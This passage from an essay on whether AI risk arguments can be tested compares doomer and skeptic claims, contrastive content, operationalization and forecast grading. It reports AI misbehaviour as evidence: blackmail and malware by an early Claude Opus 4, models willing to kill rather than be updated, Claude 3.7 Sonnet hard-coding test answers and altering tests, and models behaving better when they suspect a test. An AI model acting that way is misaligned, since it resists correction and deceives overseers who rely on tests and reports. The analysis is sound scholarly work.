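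Anthropic's later models seem to count against Threshold. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, had a rate of 0.3 percent, down from 60 percent. If we set the threshold at the level of Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable, then Mythos 5.1 looks like a highly capable system whose conduct holds up in new situations. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a related reason, since in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated.

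A defender of Threshold can thus add the hypothesis that the new models behave well only because they suspect a test. This would be ad hoc if nobody could check it, but the researchers measured how often each model wrote that it suspected a test. The hypothesis implies that the same models will attack more often in runs where they don't suspect one. Equally good behavior in many of those runs would contradict it, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

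The newer models did worse in another replication. *Deviant Machines* reports that when Anthropic replayed its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Both sets of experiments found an improvement, but they would give different verdicts under many plausible pass marks. If researchers required good conduct in 90 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 would pass in the institute's scenarios, while the newer models in Anthropic's would fail. Whether these models contradict Threshold therefore depends on which environments are on the list.

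## Do AI risk arguments rule out anything that their rivals allow?

Soares said in advance that a chatbot's good answers to moral questions would not count against his view. His critics suspect that no result from today's systems would count against it. The founders of Mechanize, a company that ultimately aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, make this complaint most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares had published two months earlier. The book argues that today's training methods will give powerful AI systems preferences very unlike ours, and that such systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

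### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu ask what the theory predicts about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), rather than asking for the superintelligence itself as proof. If the theory predicts nothing about those earlier systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make capable ones behave in a friendly way, but always held that the new evidence fitted their theories. They think Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their old claims or had always made claims too vague for evidence to contradict.

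A theory that is only about superintelligence can still have plenty of content, just as Copernicus's theory did long before anyone could check it. The complaint is really about timing, because if the book is right, people can test it only when it's too late to act on the result.

Reinterpretation and vagueness are also different faults. A reinterpreted claim once ruled something out but no longer does, while a claim that was always too vague to fail never definitely ruled anything out. We need the original wording to tell which happened, and Barnett and his co-founders quote none of it. Failing to foresee something is also different from ruling it out. In 2022 Soares expected AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the dangerous leap, so friendlier chatbots did not contradict him. They also did not support him over optimists, who expected the same.

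In the essay, Barnett and his co-founders also write that Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict this, observations of today's systems can test it, and so far they count against it. If it doesn't, the absence of plots is no evidence against it. Barnett and his co-founders therefore can't accuse the theory of both failing and being unfalsifiable on the same reading.

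In a point-by-point reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, S.K. argued that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This auxiliary hypothesis makes the absence of plots unsurprising. It also suggests that attempts should become more common as systems become able to succeed, so it is not merely ad hoc. Observers could check that prediction if somebody said how to recognize a system with a real chance of success.

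### Replies about evidence and theory

Some readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay rejected the demand for evidence from current systems. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of the dangerous behaviors will appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting them has to be logical. This is a fair defense of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, but it doesn't justify near certainty about the conclusion, since each step of a long argument can be wrong and no observation has tested it as a whole.

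Yudkowsky commented there too, but only about his pay and MIRI's changes of mission. He gave his general answer to such demands in an earlier dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, the spokesperson for a fraudulent investment scheme points out that past investors got back 144 percent in two years. An epistemologist replies that this implies nothing about the next investors without a theory connecting the two groups. Similarly, the good behavior of today's chatbots supports optimism about superintelligence only if we assume the two are alike in the relevant respects.

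On their book's website, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence. If they are right, a chatbot that blackmails people is weak evidence about superintelligence, just as a well-behaved one is, though it's still good evidence about how well present training works.

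Yudkowsky also replies that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. His defenders give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say in which minute. They add that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. Barnett objected that the chess comparison assumes a zero-sum contest between one AI and a united humanity.

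These examples support the critics more than Yudkowsky. Physicists trust the one-hour forecast because they have measured how many atoms of that kind decay in one minute, and chess players trust the program because it has already won so many games. In both cases, the theory that predicts the end point also made predictions people could check much sooner. Another commenter made the same point about astronomers, who could predict both an asteroid impact and where the asteroid would appear in the sky beforehand. The examples do show that a forecaster needn't predict every intermediate step, but a theory that supports near-certainty about the end point should usually predict something that happens before it.

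### What one claim forbids and its rival allows

Asking whether the book's theory is falsifiable at all leaves out the rival. Many people who expect catastrophe and many who don't agree about what AI will do next year. To compare them, write F(A) and F(B) for the classes of potential falsifiers of two claims. The *contrastive content* of A against B is

F(A) \ F(B),

which is everything that A forbids and B allows. The contrastive content of B against A is the reverse, F(B) \ F(A). Either difference set can be empty, so there are four cases:

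| A forbids, B allows | B forbids, A allows | What a test can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Refute both claims or neither |
| Something | Nothing | Refute A alone, but never B alone |
| Nothing | Something | Refute B alone, but never A alone |
| Something | Something | Refute either claim alone |

When only one difference set is empty, one claim has more content than the other by Popper's subclass relation. When neither is empty, the claims are non-comparable. This often helps in testing them, because each claim could be refuted by an outcome that the other allows.

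These sets settle a dispute among forum users about whether falsifiability is symmetric. A defender of MIRI held that it is, so if one side's predictions can't be tested against the other's, the reverse is also true. A critic answered by comparing the claims that Jesus will come again and that he will not. Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the second claim, but his absence tomorrow would not refute the first.

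The defender and the critic were both right, but about different relations between the theories. The defender was asking whether any observation could tell the two theories apart. This is possible whenever at least one difference set is not empty, and the relation is symmetric. The critic was asking which theory an observation could refute, and that relation can be asymmetric. For example, an observation could refute the claim that something will never happen, but not the claim that it will happen some day.

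The defender also replied that people who expect the return must give it some chance of happening tomorrow. Suppose they put that chance at one in 10,000 each day. The probability of 10,000 days (about 27 years) without a return is then 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. If the denial is true, the same record has a probability of 1, so the record favors the denial by about 2.7 to 1. Evidence can therefore steadily accumulate against a claim that no observation can refute, but only if its supporters commit to a rate. If they can lower the rate after each year without a return, they can keep that evidence as weak as they like.

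### One argument against two rivals

An argument can have a lot of content against one rival and none against another. Consider three invented forecasts about a fixed list of office jobs:

- The skeptic predicts that no AI system will be able to do half of the jobs by the end of 2030.
- The optimist predicts that a system will be able to do at least half by then, and that no AI will ever seize power.
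- The pessimist predicts that a system will be able to do at least half by then, and that some later AI will seize power.

The pessimist and the optimist both predict that AI will be able to do most of the jobs in 2030, while the skeptic predicts that it will be able to do few of them. The result can show whether the skeptic was right, but it can't separate the pessimist from the optimist, because their predictions about the jobs rule out exactly the same outcomes.

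A defender of MIRI complained that MIRI had warned that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, and that most people had denied both claims. As AI improved, the defender said, many of them accepted the first claim but dismissed the second as unfalsifiable. It's reasonable to give MIRI credit for the first claim, which did better than the skeptics' view. But that success doesn't support the prediction of catastrophe, because anyone who expected AI to be powerful and harmless predicted the same progress equally well.

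The forecasts about AI seizing power are asymmetric in the same way as the claims about Jesus. The pessimist predicts that "some later AI" will seize power but sets no deadline, so in principle only the optimist's forecast can be refuted. In practice, if an AI did seize power, there might be nobody left to record that the optimist was wrong.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the charge against the pessimists. Its author points out that they can dismiss good behavior by saying that superintelligence will be quite different or that a well-behaved model is hiding its intentions. But the author finds similar problems among skeptics, who give many different reasons for expecting safety. They share, roughly, the belief that developers will make AI safe as they made other technologies safe, by testing it and fixing what goes wrong.

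Barnett and his co-founders hold this view themselves. They credit repeated rounds of release and repair for the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. That improvement is good evidence that developers can fix many faults in language models. But the forecast "developers will fix the problems" has the same weakness as the pessimist's undated warning, because every new incident can count as the next problem to fix unless the forecaster says how long a fix may take or how much harm may happen first.

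### "Alien drives" and "human drives"

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of behavior as signs that AIs have "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with helpfulness:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed or acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update.
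- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases up to psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and his co-founders reply that all these behaviors are "distinctly human", so the list supports a theory of human drives instead. Each side is comparing the theory of alien drives with a different rival. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts it with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", and blackmail counts against that theory whether the motive behind it is human or alien. So the six behaviors could be good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares against that rival, even if they are worthless against the theory of human drives.

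We can see what each theory ruled out beforehand only if we state it more exactly than its supporters did. Grok's outburst and Claude's cheating are useful cases because we know something about what led to each.

According to S.K., xAI had reportedly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Nobody was trying to trick it. S.K. argues that almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction by playing a Nazi, as Grok did. Grok's response would contradict the theory that AIs react to instructions as most people would. It would not contradict the looser theory that an AI may do whatever some person has done, which Barnett and his co-founders rely on when they point out that Hitler was a real person. But people have done almost everything, so the looser theory rules out very little.

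The theory that AI systems have alien drives did no better at predicting Grok's response. It implies that a system whose drives match friendliness only under ordinary conditions should behave badly under some unusual ones, but it didn't imply that this instruction would create such conditions. A polite answer from Grok would also have fitted the theory.

Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the exact values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes altered the test. One user found that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. The looser theory of human drives allows this, because people cheat too. The theory of alien drives also allows it, because passing a test usually, but not always, means solving the problem.

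Researchers had also seen this kind of cheating before. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters and collected the reward on each lap. Engineers therefore already expected systems to exploit badly designed rewards, whatever they thought about drives. By Lakatos's standard, Claude's cheating was not a novel fact for either theory.

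The following table shows what five exact versions, all chosen here for illustration, imply about the two cases:

| Version | Grok's outburst | Claude's cheating |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaves well in ordinary conditions and badly in some unusual ones | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI does only things that some people have done | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI reacts to instructions as most people would | Refuted, if S.K. is right | Probably refuted |
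| Present training reliably makes released AIs behave well | Refuted | Refuted |
| Developers will eventually fix each kind of bad behavior | Allowed | Allowed |

The first two rows are closest to what each side defends, and neither case distinguishes between them. The fourth row is roughly the rival that Yudkowsky and Soares named, and both cases count against it. But Barnett and his co-founders defend something closer to the last row.

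Better evidence against human drives appears later on the same web page. Chatbots left to talk to each other drift into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other language models found delightful. In Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which users spread across the internet at its urging. Few people do such things, so a theory of human drives comes closer to ruling them out than to ruling out antisemitism. These examples are not decisive, because gibberish and bad taste may come from a lack of skill rather than an unusual goal.

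The human theory has a reason behind it, so it is more than a label for whatever happens. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train language models on vast amounts of human writing. The models must therefore learn early what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness", and may well represent these ideas much as people do. This makes alien concepts less likely, but it leaves open whether human-like concepts govern what the models do, which is where the two theories differ.

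The two sides also disagree about how much good behavior should count. Barnett and his co-founders stress that the six behaviors are rare. They compare suspecting friendly AIs of hiding hostile goals to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of being a poisoner. We have good reason to trust the colleague, because we know from long experience why people usually share food. We have no such experience with AI systems in conditions where betrayal would benefit them. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. That is correct, but they would have to say what rate of good behavior, and under what conditions, would make them doubt the theory. Bad behavior under pressure can support the theory only if perfect behavior under severe pressure would count against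 it.

### A revision by the worried

People sometimes come to feel differently about a forecast without changing what it predicts, so its empirical content, meaning what it rules out, stays the same. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit has the impression that Barnett's main prediction about AI stayed much the same over two years while Barnett's attitude to it changed considerably.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have made such a revision after experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write flawed code made it behave badly in unrelated ways. The result suggests that training one good trait might produce others. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once they start to generalize at all". In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, he and Soares call the new result "a positive update, albeit a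 minor one", and now think that "relatively weak AIs may be more useful than we would have expected".

The later wording adds no prediction, because "may be more useful" rules nothing out. Whether it withdraws an earlier prediction depends on which wording of the 2022 claim we use. If the condition is "at all", the claim covered weak systems that could handle some unfamiliar tasks, so expecting good behavior to spread in those systems is a partial retreat. If the condition is "once capabilities start to generalize far", which Yudkowsky also gave, the claim may never have covered them. We cannot compare the later wording with what the two "would have expected" either, because they give no earlier estimate of how useful weak AIs would be. So we cannot tell how large the retreat was, or even whether there was one.

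Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why the emergent misalignment result matters little for superintelligence. A model's notion of goodness may be slightly wrong, in ways that become disastrous when a powerful system pursues it. And a model may have a notion of goodness without acting on it, as when ChatGPT says that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages them. Later experiments with Mythos 5, which continued attacks it had called harmful, fit the second reason. But Soares had already made that point in 2022, so the point isn't excess content. By Worrall's test, the emergent misalignment result can't support the revised view either, because it prompted the revision. Yudkowsky and Soares deserve credit for saying openly that the result went against their expectations, which people with an unfalsifiable theory would have no reason to do.

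### A revision by the unworried

The charge of unfalsifiability has become stronger. In an earlier forum comment, Barnett wrote that MIRI researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom", which made their theories "appear unfalsifiable". In the 2025 essay, he and his co-founders call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable and describe it as "never making clear predictions in advance". Both versions are about what people have written rather than about future AI, so anyone can check them against the published record.

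The change from "rarely" to "never" adds content, because a single clear prediction by Yudkowsky or Soares would refute the later version but not the earlier one. The later version also drops the word "novel", so even a prediction that everybody else shared would refute it. But it covers only two people, whereas the earlier version covered all of MIRI's researchers, so neither rules out everything the other does. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the later version rules out more, provided that a prediction must be clear to count as novel.

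The added content has not held up well. Soares's expectation that systems would look better aligned before the dangerous leap was an advance prediction about earlier systems, and the essay's account of GPT-1 to GPT-5 agrees with it. Barnett could reply that the prediction was unclear because Soares named no measure or date, but he could not easily say that of the plots that the essay claims the theory would "most naturally predict". In Lakatos's terms, the revision made the charge bolder, but observation has not corroborated what it added. The essay's examples, that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or their friendliness, show only that they said nothing about two important matters.

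The earlier version is easier to defend. Soares's prediction was not novel, because optimists also expected AI to look better behaved as it improved. To refute the claim that novel predictions are rare, defenders of the book would have to cite several that were made before the evidence came in and that optimists at the time would have rejected.

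## Can a verbal claim be made testable without changing what it says?

People searching old essays for such predictions would soon disagree about which sentences count, unless they agreed in advance on what to look for. *Operationalization* means replacing a verbal claim with a question that a stated observation would answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "there is major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability is the study of how AI systems work inside. An exact version must leave no room for dispute about whether the progress was "major", but it may then ask about something different from what the original claim says.

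### Five choices

An invented example is the claim "AI agents will become harder to supervise", where an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human help. Turning this claim into a testable question requires choosing the systems, measure, threshold, date and judge. Pérez, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe similar steps in *Theory Building in Software Engineering*: identify the concepts, choose variables to represent them, and select the values each variable can take.

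Suppose researchers collect work logs from five companies' coding agents and insert one harmful action into each log, such as deleting a backup. Reviewers get an hour per log to find it. The question is whether the share of harmful actions they catch will be at least ten percentage points lower in December 2028 than in December 2026.

| Choice | What it adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Systems: the best-selling coding agents of five named companies | A list that anyone can check | Agents that trade shares or answer customers, and all other companies |
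| Measure: the share of planted actions that reviewers catch in an hour | A scale | The cost of supervision, and whether anyone can stop an agent once they catch it |
| Threshold: a fall of at least ten points | Smaller falls now count against the claim | Nothing |
| Date: December 2028, compared with December 2026 | A day on which the claim can fail | Every later year |
| Judge: a majority of three outside engineers | A verdict on doubtful cases, such as a reviewer who notices the deletion but thinks it harmless | Other reasonable views of what counts as a catch |

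The exact claim overlaps with the original but is a different claim. The threshold makes it stronger, and most of the other choices make it narrower. If the catch rate falls by 4 points, the exact claim is false, but the original claim that supervision got harder may still be true. If the rate falls by 12 points while agents everywhere else become easier to supervise, the exact claim is true, but the original looks doubtful.

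McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this drift. Their question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" although the original event hadn't happened, or "no" although it had. They turned one worry, that AI systems might take away people's control over their lives, into a list of conditions, any one of which would be enough for a "yes". One condition was that AI systems keep at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A list like this preserves more of a broad worry than any single measure could. But the writers also adjusted thresholds that made an answer too close to certain, which makes a question more useful but can move it further from what the expert meant.

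### Entailed and merely indicative questions

A question is *entailed* by a claim if the claim implies one answer to it, so any other answer would refute the claim. It is *merely indicative* if the claim only makes one answer more likely, so a different answer would lower our confidence in the claim without refuting it.

Suppose we give the claim about supervision a 50 percent chance of being true, and think the catch rate has a 40 percent chance of falling far enough even if the claim is false. Our confidence afterwards depends on how likely such a fall is if the claim is true:

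| If the claim is true, the fall is | Confidence after a fall | Confidence after no fall |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (entailed) | 71% | 0% |
| 80 percent likely (merely indicative) | 67% | 25% |

A successful prediction counts almost the same in both rows, so the difference matters mainly when a prediction fails. Forecasters should say beforehand which row applies. Otherwise, they can treat the question as entailed if the prediction succeeds and as a mere indication if it fails.

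The catch-rate question is only indicative, because supervision could become harder in other ways. We can make it entailed by weakening it until every reading that the author accepts implies the same answer. Suppose the author names four measures of supervision and concedes that the claim is wrong if none of them gets worse at any of the five companies by December 2028. The question "Will at least one of these 20 results get worse?" is then entailed, but the claim would pass this test very easily unless the results are closely correlated. A question that is faithful to a vague claim is usually a weak test, and making it more demanding usually means testing for something the claim doesn't imply.

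Using several questions helps make a claim testable without changing what it says. Pérez and colleagues point out that a single proposition may need several hypotheses, which soon become too many to test. They remove any hypothesis that the others already imply, which loses no content. In their case study, this eliminated more than 30 percent of the initial hypotheses.

### Broad theories and narrow tests

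The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in 2022 that verbal theories in psychology are far broader than the tests of them. One of his examples was the theory that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognizing it. In the original experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were less likely to pick him out of a lineup. More than 20 laboratories later repeated the experiment and found the effect, but they all used the same video. Yarkoni showed that if the effect varies even moderately from one video to another, these results can't establish that it holds for faces in general, however many people took part. He recommended narrower conclusions and more varied materials, and in some cases openly qualitative work instead of statistics.

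Daniël Lakens and two co-authors replied that there was no such crisis. On a Popperian view, researchers may conjecture as broadly as they like, and others then try to refute the conjecture in new settings. They also objected that nobody can list every way to measure a psychological concept, so no study can sample from such a list. Another defense comes from the psychologist Douglas Mook, who argued in 1983 that some experiments aim only to show that something can happen.

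The first reply is right about conjectures, but it doesn't justify reporting a broad theory as established after one narrow test. The objection about lists is also sound, and it explains why an agreed list of measures matters so much. If the catch rate fell at all five companies, researchers would have learned something about supervising coding agents by reading their logs. They would need to test other agents and other kinds of supervision before saying much about "AI agents".

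Some claims may lose too much if they are quantified. For these, Li (2026) suggests a simpler safeguard in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, which is for qualitative researchers to list, before starting fieldwork, the observations that would make their theory untenable. A researcher who thinks that a community shares its goods equally might list systematic hoarding by its leaders, and agree not to dismiss it later as an exception. Li gives Margaret Mead's study of Samoa as an example of what goes wrong without such a list. Mead held that Samoan adolescents had relaxed attitudes to sex, and she treated the strict rule of virginity for ceremonial maidens as a minor exception.

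Li doesn't report testing this proposal, and a list covers only what its author thought of. Someone must also decide whether the hoarding was systematic. But the proposal changes the claim less than a threshold would, and people who make verbal claims about AI could adopt it with very little effort. For example, whoever made the claim about supervision could write, "I was wrong if companies halve the number of people who watch their agents and serious accidents don't increase."

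### Many small questions about one large claim

Philip Tetlock connects large claims to small tests with *question clusters*, sets of short-term questions that each bear on a large question nobody can settle directly. A cluster on supervision might include questions about the catch rate, agents that switch off their own monitoring, and insurers that refuse to cover agents' mistakes. No single answer would settle the large question, but forecasters could track which conclusion the answers support.

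A cluster needs some rule for choosing its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute developed *conditional trees* for this purpose. In a 2022–2023 project at the institute, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change their estimate, and said by how much. McCaslin's team turned these events into 75 precise questions.

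The project scored each question by its *value of information*, which is how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. Uncertainty about an event of probability *p*, in bits, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This uncertainty is largest, at one bit, when *p* is one half. To score a question, we take a person's present uncertainty and subtract the average uncertainty they expect to have after the answer. Dividing the result by their present uncertainty gives the share of it that they expect the answer to remove.

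The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supplies numbers for an example. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance that a certain question resolves "yes" at 20 percent. They would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7 percent after a "no". Their uncertainty about catastrophe is 0.81 bits now and would average 0.77 bits afterwards, so the answer should remove about 5 percent of it on average.

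Eight superforecasters rated how informative 13 of the project's questions were, along with ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Learning the answer to the highest-scoring one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the project's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

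These scores come from few people. One strongly positive opinion accounted for much of the top 2030 question's rank, and for every question at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer. The screening was also unreliable. The project included one question chosen at random from those that had done badly in an earlier round, and the experts then ranked it second among those for 2030.

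The score is also limited, however many people participate, because it measures how far they expect their opinions to move. A question can therefore score highly because people draw the wrong conclusion from it. All the questions can only provide evidence about extinction by 2100, since nothing that happens by 2030, short of extinction itself, would guarantee it or rule it out.

### Why an answer may leave two camps as far apart as before

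Discussion alone seems to do little to settle disputes about AI risk. In a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much. The institute then ran a smaller project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

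The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would move their forecasts closer together or further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute scored these questions by their *value of discrimination*, the expected change in the gap between two people's forecasts once the answer is known. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical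 pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

A small piece of mathematics helps explain why such questions are hard to find. A consistent forecaster's average estimate after an answer must equal the present estimate, or the forecaster should change it now. If two people agree on how likely a "yes" is, the average difference between their estimates therefore stays the same, and the gap can't be expected to shrink. It can shrink only if they disagree about the answer, as in this invented case:

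| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 80% | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Gap in points | | 28 | 29 | 9 |

The worried expert expects an average gap of 25 points after the question is answered, and the skeptic expects 13. The institute suggests that people who had such a question would already disagree less. The table shows that they could still disagree as much, but only if the two sides make opposed predictions about the near future. In the terms used for AI risk arguments, their views need contrastive content that people can observe soon. The institute found that questions resolving by 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

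The size of the disagreement also depended on the wording of the main question. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the worried group. One reader objected to the focus on extinction, which they thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. They also asked whether AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force", a phrase from another question, if people chose to follow faithful AI advisers.

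Researchers in other fields also fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on research. In about 34 percent of the responses, scholars reported a change of belief. In 24 percent they reported no change, and in 41 percent they said the matter was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's intuition holds, which narrows a verbal claim without settling which side was right.

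### The institute's newest panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's designers often start from a verbal claim. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, describes questions built around the claim that AI-driven research will cause an explosion of AI capabilities. A later round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population. The experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

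One LEAP question was confused with the claim behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23 percent if every panelist were certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and the rest "slow", and in that case they would all be certain that most of the panel would choose slow progress. Critics pointed this out, and commenters on *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report.

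*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgments, so that researchers can score answers that no observation will settle soon. The method is reasonable, but it changes the question from one about AI to one about forecasters' opinions.

In September 2026 the institute also introduced a dashboard where AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Some forecasts are conditional on faster or slower AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge. Automated forecasts would make it practical to score thousands of candidate questions instead of 13, though someone would still have to check that the questions match the claim.

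### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence. It mixes exact predictions with description, so people have had to grade both. One exact prediction was that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, and graders agree that the prediction was too high.

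In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. It found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace. Even the 65 percent figure required a judgment about how to average, because 7 of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. The group averaged over categories and got 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

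The descriptions were harder to grade. The scenario said that developers would update their models "frequently", and the group counted this as correct. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B. The scenario also predicted no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group couldn't decide whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode counted, because users' prompts had contributed to it.

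Outsiders used other methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was about one month behind, since the predictions for August had come true by the end of September. That is roughly five months of predicted progress in six, or 83 percent of the pace. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had expected slower progress, found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later. The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), which one person runs with the help of AI agents, sorts 53 predictions into six groups:

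| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

None of these graders reports how many items were too vague to grade. The tracker has no such category, and a vague prediction could end up under "emerging" or "on track". None of them had independent judges grade the same list, either. The tracker's verdicts are checked against the AI Futures Project's own grades where possible, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the predictions were clear.

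Other forecasts have raised the same problems. The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026. In *How did Leopold do* (2026), a grader called this the essay's clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't that bad, and the grader softened the wording. They accepted the same figures but had not agreed on how large an error would count as a miss. A later scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), improves on this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

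Exact wording reduces such disputes but does not end them. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts, which were written to be falsifiable within a year. It counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial hits, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits.

### Agreement among judges as a test of content

These gradings suggest a way to check whether a verbal claim has definite content. Before the outcome is known, we could write 100 short reports of possible outcomes and ask two judges, working separately, which reports would contradict the claim. If the judges often disagree, the claim has no definite class of potential falsifiers for its readers, even if its author had one in mind.

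Raw agreement can mislead, because judges sometimes agree by luck. Researchers who classify texts therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Li recommends a kappa of at least 0.80 between independent coders of interviews. Here are three invented results, with the disagreements split evenly between the judges:

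| Claim | Both say "contradicts" | Both say "does not" | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will become harder to supervise | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| The catch rate will fall by ten points | 49 | 49 | 2 | 98% | 0.96 |
| Agents may become somewhat harder to supervise | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |

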